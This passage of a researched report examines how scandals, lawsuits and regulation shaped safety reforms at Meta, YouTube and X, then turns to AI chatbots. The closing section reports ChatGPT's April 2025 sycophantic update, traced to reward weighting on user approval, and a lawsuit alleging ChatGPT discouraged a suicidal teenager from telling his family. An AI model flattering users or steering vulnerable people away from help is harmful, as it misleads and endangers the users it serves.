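Researchers also dispute how much harm social media does. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on a claim that experts have repeatedly rejected. In late 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. A small or zero average effect can coexist with serious harm to some children, and the Los Angeles jury had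 to decide only what had happened to one woman. The deception claims required proof that Meta misled people, which doesn't depend on the average effect either. But the time limits apply to every teenager on the two apps, so the average effect matters in judging whether the limits are worthwhile. The states' trial ended before a jury could weigh that evidence.

### Infinite scroll and adults' feeds

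Other critics think the settlement requires too little of Meta. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not address infinite scroll. Meta can still rank teenagers' feeds by predicted engagement unless they choose the chronological one, and it can leave adults' feeds unchanged. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) says more will be needed to deal with Meta's underlying data practices. The Center for Digital Democracy welcomed the night block and the daily limit but wants independent scrutiny of the systems that identify which users are children.

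Making the chronological feed optional probably weakens it considerably, because few teenagers may seek out a less absorbing version of Instagram. The two-hour limit matters more. It leaves the ranking objective unchanged, but once a teenager reaches the limit, a more compelling feed cannot add more time that day, except on long videos.

Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law says the settlement relies too much on parents. That is a fair criticism of the supervision tools, which work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts. Linking also gives parents the usernames of everyone messaging their child, which EFF considers a serious loss of privacy. But the settlement depends less on parents than Jain implies, because its main restrictions apply by default to teenagers whose parents do nothing, as long as Meta identifies them correctly.

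Béjar warned parents and officials not to treat the settlement as an "all clear". Meta's earlier safety features often failed when he tested them, and the new ones may also fail. There is no evidence yet on whether teenagers are sleeping more or feeling better, because the settlement is so recent.

### Rivals and courts since August

Legal experts thought the settlement would put pressure on Meta's competitors (Bell, 2026, *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*). About a month later, TikTok settled with Alabama. It agreed to pay $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. The conditional payment gives Alabama a financial interest in persuading other states to accept TikTok's terms. Some of the product terms use the same language as Meta's, but Keller judges them considerably weaker, so their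 spread to other states could lower the standard that Meta said it wanted the industry to meet.

The settlement did not cover the lawsuits brought by families and school districts. Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, in which two plaintiffs sued Meta and Snap, began on 28 October. The plaintiffs' complaints included endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of the consecutive days on which two users have exchanged messages (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). YouTube and TikTok had settled with one plaintiff, a Florida teenager, by the end of June (Stan, 2026, *TikTok settles second addiction case*). Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the trial without a verdict (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

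Settling case by case can compensate the people who sued, but it also keeps internal documents and executives away from juries. When an agreement is confidential, as TikTok's with the Florida teenager is, other users cannot learn from it whether the company changed anything.

### Addictive design in European law

The European Union can act against the same features more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design poses to users' well-being, so the European Commission does not have to prove that a feature injured a particular child. In August 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded people for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened a case about it. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and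 personalized recommendations broke the act, and said TikTok should change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding and could contest it before any final decision. The Commission has also been investigating Facebook and Instagram over addictive design since May 2024. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta in 2025 would be about $12.1 billion, the same as the guaranteed payment to the American states.

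## Meta's 2025 reversal of its moderation policies

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending much of the content moderation Facebook had built up since 2016, largely in response to scandals. The reversal is a good test of whether reforms prompted by scandals last. European law gives regulators continuing power over how Meta designs its products, but nothing comparable in the United States protected this moderation.

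### What Meta ended or loosened

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the changes in a post called "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". The best-known change ended Meta's use of independent fact-checkers in the United States. Facebook had begun working with them in December 2016, after an outcry over false stories in that year's presidential election. When they rated a post false, Facebook labeled it and showed it to fewer people. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system modeled on X's in which volunteers add context to posts.

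Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct worldwide. It dropped restrictions on speech about immigration and gender, according to UltraViolet, an American women's rights group. Users may now call gay and transgender people mentally ill, and the rules no longer specifically forbid calling women "household objects".

In a less visible change, Meta stopped using software to scan posts for every type of violation. The software would now look only for serious ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. Meta would rely on user reports for the rest, an approach that had worked badly in Myanmar. The company also stopped demoting most posts that its software had flagged only as possible violations. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that the end of routine scanning might matter most.

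Meta also lifted its limits on political content and began recommending political posts again. It had been showing people less political content since 2021, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became harder to see on Facebook over that period.

### Wrongful removals and a new president

Meta mainly argued that it had been removing too much content. It said that in December 2024 it was taking down millions of items a day, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. Zuckerberg also called the fact-checkers politically biased. FIRE, a free-speech group, noted that the changes matched its own recommendations. EFF (2025) gave more qualified support, pointing out that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

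Critics thought Meta was adapting to the incoming government. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described executives moving quickly after the election to repair relations with conservatives. Trump had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg. When a reporter asked Trump on the day of the announcement whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably." Meta had given $1 million to his inauguration, and later that month it agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol riot.

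Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* attributes the decision to fear of retribution and to frustration with high error rates, and both explanations are probably right. But errors cannot explain why Meta rewrote the rules themselves, since a company can apply a strict rule accurately. Shalvey (2025) reported that Zuckerberg also openly cited the election, calling it a "cultural tipping point". Senators had pressed him in 2018 to remove more content, but by 2025 the president-elect wanted him to remove less. Fear of losing political goodwill, one of the pressures behind reputation-driven safety, led Facebook to loosen its moderation after earlier leading it to moderate more.

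### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest since 2018, and spam removals halved, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Meta said its moderation mistakes in the United States had also fallen by about half. By August, it put that drop at more than 75% in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

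These figures do not establish that Meta's judgment improved, because a company that removes half as much content at the same error rate will make half as many mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Compared with the rough estimate of 80% to 90% from December 2024, that suggests a modest gain. But precision does not account for violating content that Meta fails to remove, so a platform could score highly while removing very little.

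Meta publishes an estimate, called prevalence, of how often users see rule-breaking content that it has missed. A spokesman told AFP that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). This is weak evidence because Meta had narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, so posts that the new rules allow no longer count, however many people see them.

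The January announcement did not loosen the rules on violent and graphic images, so figures on such images are somewhat easier to compare over time.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New reviewer training and procedures, which affected how it labels samples |
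| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure roughly tripled, partly because of how Meta measured it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said AI would help measure prevalence in later reports, which makes the newest figure even harder to compare with older ones. The clearest evidence of a real increase is Meta's own statement that its changes to reduce mistakes increased violent content in the second quarter of 2025, after which it took steps to limit the rise. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

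### Abuse of members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, conducted the largest outside study. It collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives in the six months before the change and the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reported that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. The counts below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), and the rates are calculated from them.

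| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Total comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, which accounts for much of the increase in abusive comments. As a share of all comments, threats rose by about two thirds and hateful comments by about 70%, while bullying did not rise. The rate better reflects how well Meta was moderating, while the count is closer to what a politician experiences. Meta may have caused some of the extra volume, because it had started recommending political posts again. But the second period also covered the first months of a new administration, when people had more to argue about. The AI classifier was about 79% accurate, so the counts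 are rough.

The study is stronger evidence against Meta's plan to rely on user reports. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while reports from the public rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, so users did not make up for the lost scanning. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has asked Meta to restore that scanning.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which had helped organize the 2020 boycott of Facebook, blamed the rollback for a spike in antisemitic comments aimed at Jewish members of Congress. It had analyzed 337,763 comments from early 2025 on 30 members' pages. Meta called the method flawed and said its old rules would have allowed all but one of the examples, JNS reported. In early 2026 the ADL reported to Instagram 253 accounts and posts linked to white supremacists, designated terrorist organizations and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 19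 of them and said in 20 cases that it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to Israel National News. The ADL chose the material and decided that it broke the rules, but the result resembles what Human Rights Myanmar found when it reported posts. Terrorism is also among the subjects Meta said it would keep scanning for.

### Community notes and fact-checks

A Community Notes contributor writes up to 500 characters with a link to a source. Others rate the note, and Meta publishes it only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta started from X's published formula, which predicts each rating as

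rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a constant and iᵤ reflects how generous the rater usually is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which the software infers from past ratings. Their product captures approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The term iₙ measures the note's appeal to raters across viewpoints, and X publishes a note when iₙ is high enough. This keeps out partisan notes, but it can also block an accurate note when the two sides disagree about the facts.

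Fact-checkers' labels and community notes can both work. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people and found that fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. The labels also worked, though less strongly, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts on X fell by almost half once a community note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happened before the note arrived. Users who receive notes do not seem to post misleading content less often afterward (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

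Another weakness of Meta's version is that a note doesn't change a post's reach, whereas a fact-checker's rating could reduce it. However, volunteers can add notes to politicians' posts, which Meta's fact-checking program had exempted.

The two systems also cover different claims. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as the fact-checking program did. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Mantzarlis formerly ran the network that certifies fact-checkers, and AFP's choices are an imperfect guide to what most needs correcting, but the gap is still too large for notes to replace fact-checking.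 By September 2025, Meta had published only 6% of the 15,000 notes submitted, according to Social Media Today.

Meta asked its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out of an expansion of Community Notes. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* the board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and warned that a single scale of opinion may misrepresent societies divided by religion, language or caste. Meta had not given the board enough data to judge how notes were working in the United States. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it may later end fact-checking. The Oversight Board (2026) objected that notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. Fourteen organizations in the region take part in Meta's fact-checking program, according to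 LatamChequea (2026), a network of fact-checkers. If they lose Meta's funding, the volunteers who write notes could have fewer reliable sources to cite. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how notes depend on fact-checkers, reports that 7.8% of fact-checking organizations relied on Meta for almost all their funding.

### Advertisers and users stayed

No boycott on the scale of 2020 followed. The advertising agency Code3 (2025) told clients who wanted extra safeguards that they could hire an outside brand-safety company. The advertisers' alliance that might once have coordinated a response had closed five months earlier. Meta's revenue kept growing in 2025, and the number of daily users of its apps rose 7% to 3.58 billion in December.

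Meta also protected advertisers from some of the consequences. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes* (2026), ads do not appear beside a post that has a note, much as YouTube kept ads off demonetized videos.

404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* describes a survey of 7,000 users from groups that the hateful-conduct rules are meant to protect. Most said they felt less safe. Campaign groups opposed to the changes ran the survey, and people who shared their view may have been more likely to answer. If users left because they felt less safe, there were evidently too few of them to show in Meta's figures.

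### Which reforms survived

| Reform | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fact-checking, from 2016 | Ended in the United States, continuing in most other places |
| Automatic detection of lesser violations | Cut back, except for some protection of teenagers |
| Hate speech rules | Loosened worldwide |
| Ban on the QAnon movement, 2020 | Narrowed to content that also shows signs of a threat |
| CrowdTangle | Closed in August 2024 |
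| Removal of misinformation likely to lead to violence, 2018 | Kept |
| Regular enforcement reports, from 2018 | Kept, but twice a year instead of quarterly |
| Oversight Board, from 2020 | Kept |
| Privacy program under the FTC's order | Kept, and legally binding |
| Protections for teenagers | Kept, and binding in most states since the 2026 settlement |

The retreat began before Trump's return, as the company's handling of CrowdTangle shows. Facebook bought the tool in 2016, and what journalists found with it often embarrassed the company. Facebook broke up the team behind it in 2021. Meta said the tool's replacement, the Meta Content Library, gave a fuller picture, but most commercial newsrooms could not use it. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company has since expanded researchers' access. Journalists still lost a quick way to find and publicize harm.

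The Oversight Board has survived with limited power. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but can reject its policy advice, and the board has no authority over ranking. In April 2025 it criticized Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without saying whether the company had assessed their effect on human rights. It still overrules Meta, as in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), where it ordered the removal of a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees. Meta says it has agreed to carry out or explore 80% of the board's 326 recommendations, a figure that includes reforms it has only promised to consider.

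In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta was still making mistakes in both directions. Meta had wrongly removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during his campaign. The reversal was supposed to prevent such errors. The board also said Meta had never published the measures of its election work that the board requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

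Legal duties explain some of what Meta kept, though it also kept the board and the rule against misinformation likely to cause violence. It changed the timing of its enforcement reports partly to match the reports required by the Digital Services Act. The Act also gives researchers a right to public data, and in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made such data too hard to obtain. European law protects fact-checking less firmly because it does not require platforms to employ fact-checkers. In a report updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating whether to continue its existing practices against disinformation in Europe.

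### Twitter after 2022

Twitter had gone further two years earlier. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, he dismissed most of its staff, dissolved its outside safety council and restored many banned accounts. The company told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% and its safety engineers by about 80%. Daniel Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than in the months before.

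Advertisers punished Twitter in a way they never punished Meta. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. He did not rebuild the safety teams, and he later sued the advertisers. Musk controlled a private company and could accept losses that most managers would try to avoid, so even a severe loss of revenue did not bring the old moderation back. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for denying researchers access to public data.

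## What scandal changed on social media and what it did not

After Musk bought Twitter, the company lost about half its advertising revenue but did not rebuild its moderation. YouTube tightened its advertising rules in 2017 in response to a boycott that threatened less than 1% of Google's advertising revenue. The size of the loss alone therefore can't explain how a company responds to a scandal. The table compares seven cases. Times are counted from the first prominent public criticism unless the table gives another starting point.

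| Case | Harm | Who bore it | Who could punish the company | Main reforms | Time to change | Did they last? | Evidence that harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, 2018 | Incitement and threats | Rohingya, other Muslims, government critics | US senators, the UN, the foreign press | Content rules, enforcement capacity | Up to 5 months, but over 5 years from the first private warning | Partly | Weak, with no earlier baseline |
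| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Loss of control over personal data | Up to 87 million users | Regulators, courts, investors | Limits on developers, legal duties | Weeks for the limits, 16 months for the FTC order | Yes | Little, since the main fix came in 2015 |
| YouTube boycotts, 2017–2019 | Ads beside extremist videos, and income for their makers | Advertisers, viewers | Advertisers | Advertising rules, enforcement capacity | About 2 months | Yes | None for viewers |
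| Stop Hate for Profit, 2020 | Hate speech and harassment | The people targeted | Advertisers, staff | Content rules, governance | Days to 4 months | Partly, with hate speech rules loosened in 2025 | None |
| YouTube recommendations, 2018–2019 | Promotion of conspiracy theories and extremism | Viewers, the people targeted | Advertisers, legislators | Product design (demotion) | About 1 year | YouTube says so | Conspiracy recommendations down 40% by February 2020 |
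| Haugen disclosures, 2021 | Poor body image, unwanted contact, divisive posts | Teenagers, other users | Congress, state attorneys general | Product design (mostly safety tools) | 2 weeks to pause Instagram Kids, 3 years for Teen Accounts | Partly, with many tools failing tests | None published |
| Youth-harm trials, 2026 | Compulsive use and related harm | Teenagers | Courts, state attorneys general | Legal duties, product design | Almost 5 years from Haugen's leak | Due to last 10 years | Too early |

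### Which reforms came first

Facebook and YouTube usually changed their content rules and enforcement within months of public criticism. Most changes to product design took longer, from about a year for YouTube's demotion of borderline videos to almost five years for the limits on teenagers' use. Companies would act in this order if they weighed the expense of a fix against the damage from exposure. No company in the seven cases stopped ranking mainly by predicted engagement. Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions" as its new ranking objective in January 2018, but this was another measure of engagement, and Facebook chose it partly to slow a decline in posting.

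Seven cases at two companies are a small sample, and they aren't independent. The last two involve much the same harm. A scandal may also become famous partly because the company responded badly, so a list of well-known scandals could miss some quick and effective reforms.

In these cases, how readily companies adopted a reform depended more on how it affected use of the product than on whether it was a rule or a design change. Facebook took less than two weeks to pause Instagram Kids, an entire product, which had no users to lose. But Zuckerberg would not extend a promising change to how Facebook ranked reshared posts if it significantly reduced interactions. Facebook also waited to hire more reviewers for Myanmar until the problem became an international scandal, even though hiring them would have cost very little.

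Companies also had reason to prefer reforms that the public would notice. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026) reports that the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting the "Take a Break" reminder when very few teenagers used it. Meta settled before a jury could decide whether the allegation was true.

Reforms lasted best when a regulator could enforce them or advertisers still wanted them. The FTC's privacy order and YouTube's threshold for earning ad income are still in force, while Meta loosened its hate speech rules once political pressure changed direction.

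### Why YouTube changed its ranking in 2019

YouTube's demotion of borderline videos does not fit the pattern well because it changed the ranking without a court order or a new law. YouTube could demote these videos and keep almost all of its engagement because they made up so little of its watch time. Facebook's data scientists faced a harder problem because they were objecting to the comments and reshares that its ranking was built to produce. YouTube's example shows that publicity can change a ranking system when the company can isolate the harmful material without losing much engagement, but it gives little reason to expect a company to change a ranking objective that earns it money.

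### Why Meta accepted limits on use in 2026

The settlement fits the pattern less easily, because its two-hour daily limit directly reduces the time teenagers can spend on Instagram and Facebook. The main difference was legal compulsion, since Meta faced enormous potential liability and judges were already prepared to order changes to its products. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here's what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta on 6 August to pay $567 million and change how young people can use its platforms. Meta settled with the other states 20 days later.

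Even so, the limits the states obtained cost Meta relatively little. They apply to teenagers, who bring in very little of its revenue, while adults can still scroll without a limit. The Center for Digital Democracy calculates that $17 billion spread over ten years is about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly ten days' profit. This calculation includes the conditional $5 billion but not the value of teenagers as future adult users.

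### When the people harmed are also the people who pay

A company's customers can punish it by buying less, and its investors can demand a higher return, but people who have no dealings with the company can do neither. This suggests that reputation should protect customers and investors better than outsiders. Economists have tested this idea in other industries by studying share prices.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke environmental laws, which mostly harms outsiders. A summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova lists 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. The companies' market value fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties. Investors seem to have priced in the fines and cleanup costs and expected little further loss from reputational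 damage. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares customers and outsiders more directly. It covers 40 cases in which British authorities penalized companies for financial misconduct between 2001 and 2011. During that period, the authorities usually said nothing publicly until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and its legal cost at the same time. Private lawsuits rarely followed. In most American cases, the news comes out in stages over years, which makes legal losses hard to separate from reputational ones.

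For each company and day, the researchers calculated an abnormal return, the part of the share price change that movements in the whole market do not explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

*R* is the company's return that day and *Rₘ* is the market's. The researchers estimated α and β from 260 earlier trading days to show how the shares normally moved with the market. They added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, then subtracted the fine and any compensation. The remaining fall was the reputational loss. The table gives averages as percentages of each company's market value.

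| | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change after subtracting the penalty | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The third-party cases included weak controls on money laundering and trades intended to move a share price. Neither of the positive figures differs significantly from zero. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was about nine times the fine, but the companies that harmed only third parties accounted for none of it. When Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, the penalty, the period and the industry, the gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points but remained statistically significant. In a column for VoxEU, they concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

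Fourteen third-party cases is a small sample, and share prices reflect what investors expect, not what managers do next. The finding still fits much of the social media record. The Rohingya brought Facebook almost no revenue and waited longest for help. YouTube gave advertisers new controls within weeks, which addressed their own complaint by separating their ads from the videos. The advertisers' status as paying customers seems to have influenced both the kind of remedy YouTube chose and how quickly it acted.

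Users are harder to classify. They deal with the company every day but give it attention instead of money, and many find it hard to leave. Facebook's shares fell 18% after the Cambridge Analytica reports, far more than the average in the British study, but the fall also reflected fear of regulation, and the shares recovered within two months. Armour and colleagues also found smaller percentage losses at larger companies. The largest company in their sample was worth £108 billion, and Meta is worth several times that, so a typical scandal may lower Meta's share price by a smaller percentage than their averages suggest.

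The explanation fails in some cases. Facebook eventually hired reviewers for Myanmar, and YouTube demoted conspiracy videos that mainly harmed viewers and the people the videos attacked. Legislators and journalists had taken up both complaints, which gave the companies a reason to respond regardless of the victims' spending.

### Fear of legislation

New law is the best-documented alternative to scandal as a cause of change. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced the most changes, 42, in 2021. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code took effect that September, requiring online services to give children strong privacy settings by default unless they had a compelling reason not to.

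Of the 63 changes that protected children automatically, the companies made only 12 before 2021 and 25 in 2021. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default in July 2021, two months before Haugen's documents appeared, so her leak cannot have caused that change. YouTube turned autoplay off by default for younger users the same year, an early change to a feature that increases use, five years before Meta's settlement.

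Wood, a former regulator, attributes many of the changes to legislation and regulation, but that conclusion relies heavily on timing. He asked 50 companies for information, and only eight replied, none fully. The companies also faced public criticism in 2021, including objections from state attorneys general to Instagram Kids. Britain wrote its code partly in response to public concern, so law and scandal are not fully separate explanations.

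Legal pressure does not reliably produce effective reforms either. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, reviews Wood's second report, on 2024 to 2026. In that period, the four large companies mostly added tools such as parental controls, which protect a child only if somebody finds them and turns them on. A separate British study found that about a third of children had bypassed an age check. The second report recommends mandatory safety testing before a product reaches children, according to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*.

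Evidence from other industries also suggests that voluntary reform works better with a legal threat behind it. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) examines industries including films, video games, broadcast advertising and airline reservation systems. It favors combining self-regulation with credible threats of government regulation, though it describes its sample as small and exploratory.

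### Elections, staff and ordinary improvement

Elections help explain several of Facebook's decisions, including starting fact-checking after the 2016 presidential vote and making emergency ranking changes around the 2020 one. They are a poor explanation for why it hired Burmese reviewers, and they don't consistently lead a company toward more safety. Zuckerberg cited the 2024 election when he loosened Meta's moderation.

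Staff often understood the problems before the public did. YouTube employees proposed the plan that the company rejected in 2016, and Facebook employees persuaded their company to make some ranking changes in 2019 and 2020, before Haugen's leak. Staff had much less success when a fix threatened engagement. Haugen and Béjar put more pressure on Facebook by giving evidence to outsiders than they had by raising concerns internally.

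Some improvements would have come without scandal. Facebook had closed most apps' access to friends' data almost three years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, and YouTube was already demonetizing videos before the 2017 boycott. Detection software was improving, which made it easier to enforce rules in Burmese and to identify borderline videos. But technical progress can't explain why Facebook started listening to Burmese activists only in 2018. Scandal best explains that change and YouTube's quick concessions to advertisers. Britain's code explains the 2021 default protections for children at least as well as scandal does.

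### What the law gained from scandal

A scandal's effect went beyond what the company changed in the following months, because regulators and courts used what the scandals had uncovered. State attorneys general cited the reports on Haugen's documents when they opened their investigation of Instagram. Béjar later told a jury what he had reported to Zuckerberg. EPIC credits the settlement to years of pressure from advocates, families and attorneys general. The Cambridge Analytica scandal prompted the FTC's investigation and helped pass a privacy law in California. Some of the promises Facebook made in response to that scandal later counted against Meta in New Mexico.

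Scandals also gave officials a public reason to bring cases that would take years and might fail. OPB notes that people have compared the youth-harm lawsuits to the 1990s lawsuits against tobacco companies, which led to record settlements and changed how the public talked about cigarettes.

A scandal can help in this way only if a law fits the harm and an official is willing to use it. The FTC could fine Facebook $5 billion because an earlier order was in place, and the states could sue Meta under existing consumer protection laws. Rohingya refugees had much stronger evidence of suffering, but Section 230 was an obstacle to their claims in the United States. Even where the law fit, it was slow. A girl who was 13 when the *Journal* published Instagram's research was 17 or 18 when Meta agreed to the new limits.

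## Scandals over AI chatbots: ChatGPT, Character.AI and Grok

When a chatbot harms people, they are often its own users, who can cancel a subscription or sue. A chatbot also produces its own words and images, so its maker can't easily argue, as Facebook does, that it only hosts other people's speech. For both reasons, scandals should be more effective against chatbot makers than they were against social media companies. Three cases between 2024 and 2026 give some evidence on this. They involve OpenAI's ChatGPT; Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters; and Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X.

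### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later said the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

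The company explained the cause in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Part of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the company decides how much each one counts. With only two signals, the calculation would be roughly

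reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Suppose an honest answer about the cafe scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.95. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.59. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering answer does, 0.73 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described a shift of this kind. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Facebook's ranking formula also rewarded predicted approval, but it could only choose among posts that people had already written, whereas a reward signal changes what the model writes.

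OpenAI's standard tests had gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that people who tried this version were also more likely to come back every day. By then the rate at which users returned had become an important measure inside the company.

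OpenAI reversed the update quickly, though no court or regulator had asked it to. Two days after completing the release, it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. Going back was easy because the earlier version was ready to use. But that version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

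OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking its release, to test for sycophancy, and to give hands-on testers more influence. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change to the reward signals is more fundamental than most of the reforms at Facebook and YouTube. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval, and some people may stay satisfied with a flattering chatbot for a long time.

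### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, the same theory that families had used against Meta. According to Fortune (2025), it alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also says OpenAI automatically blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

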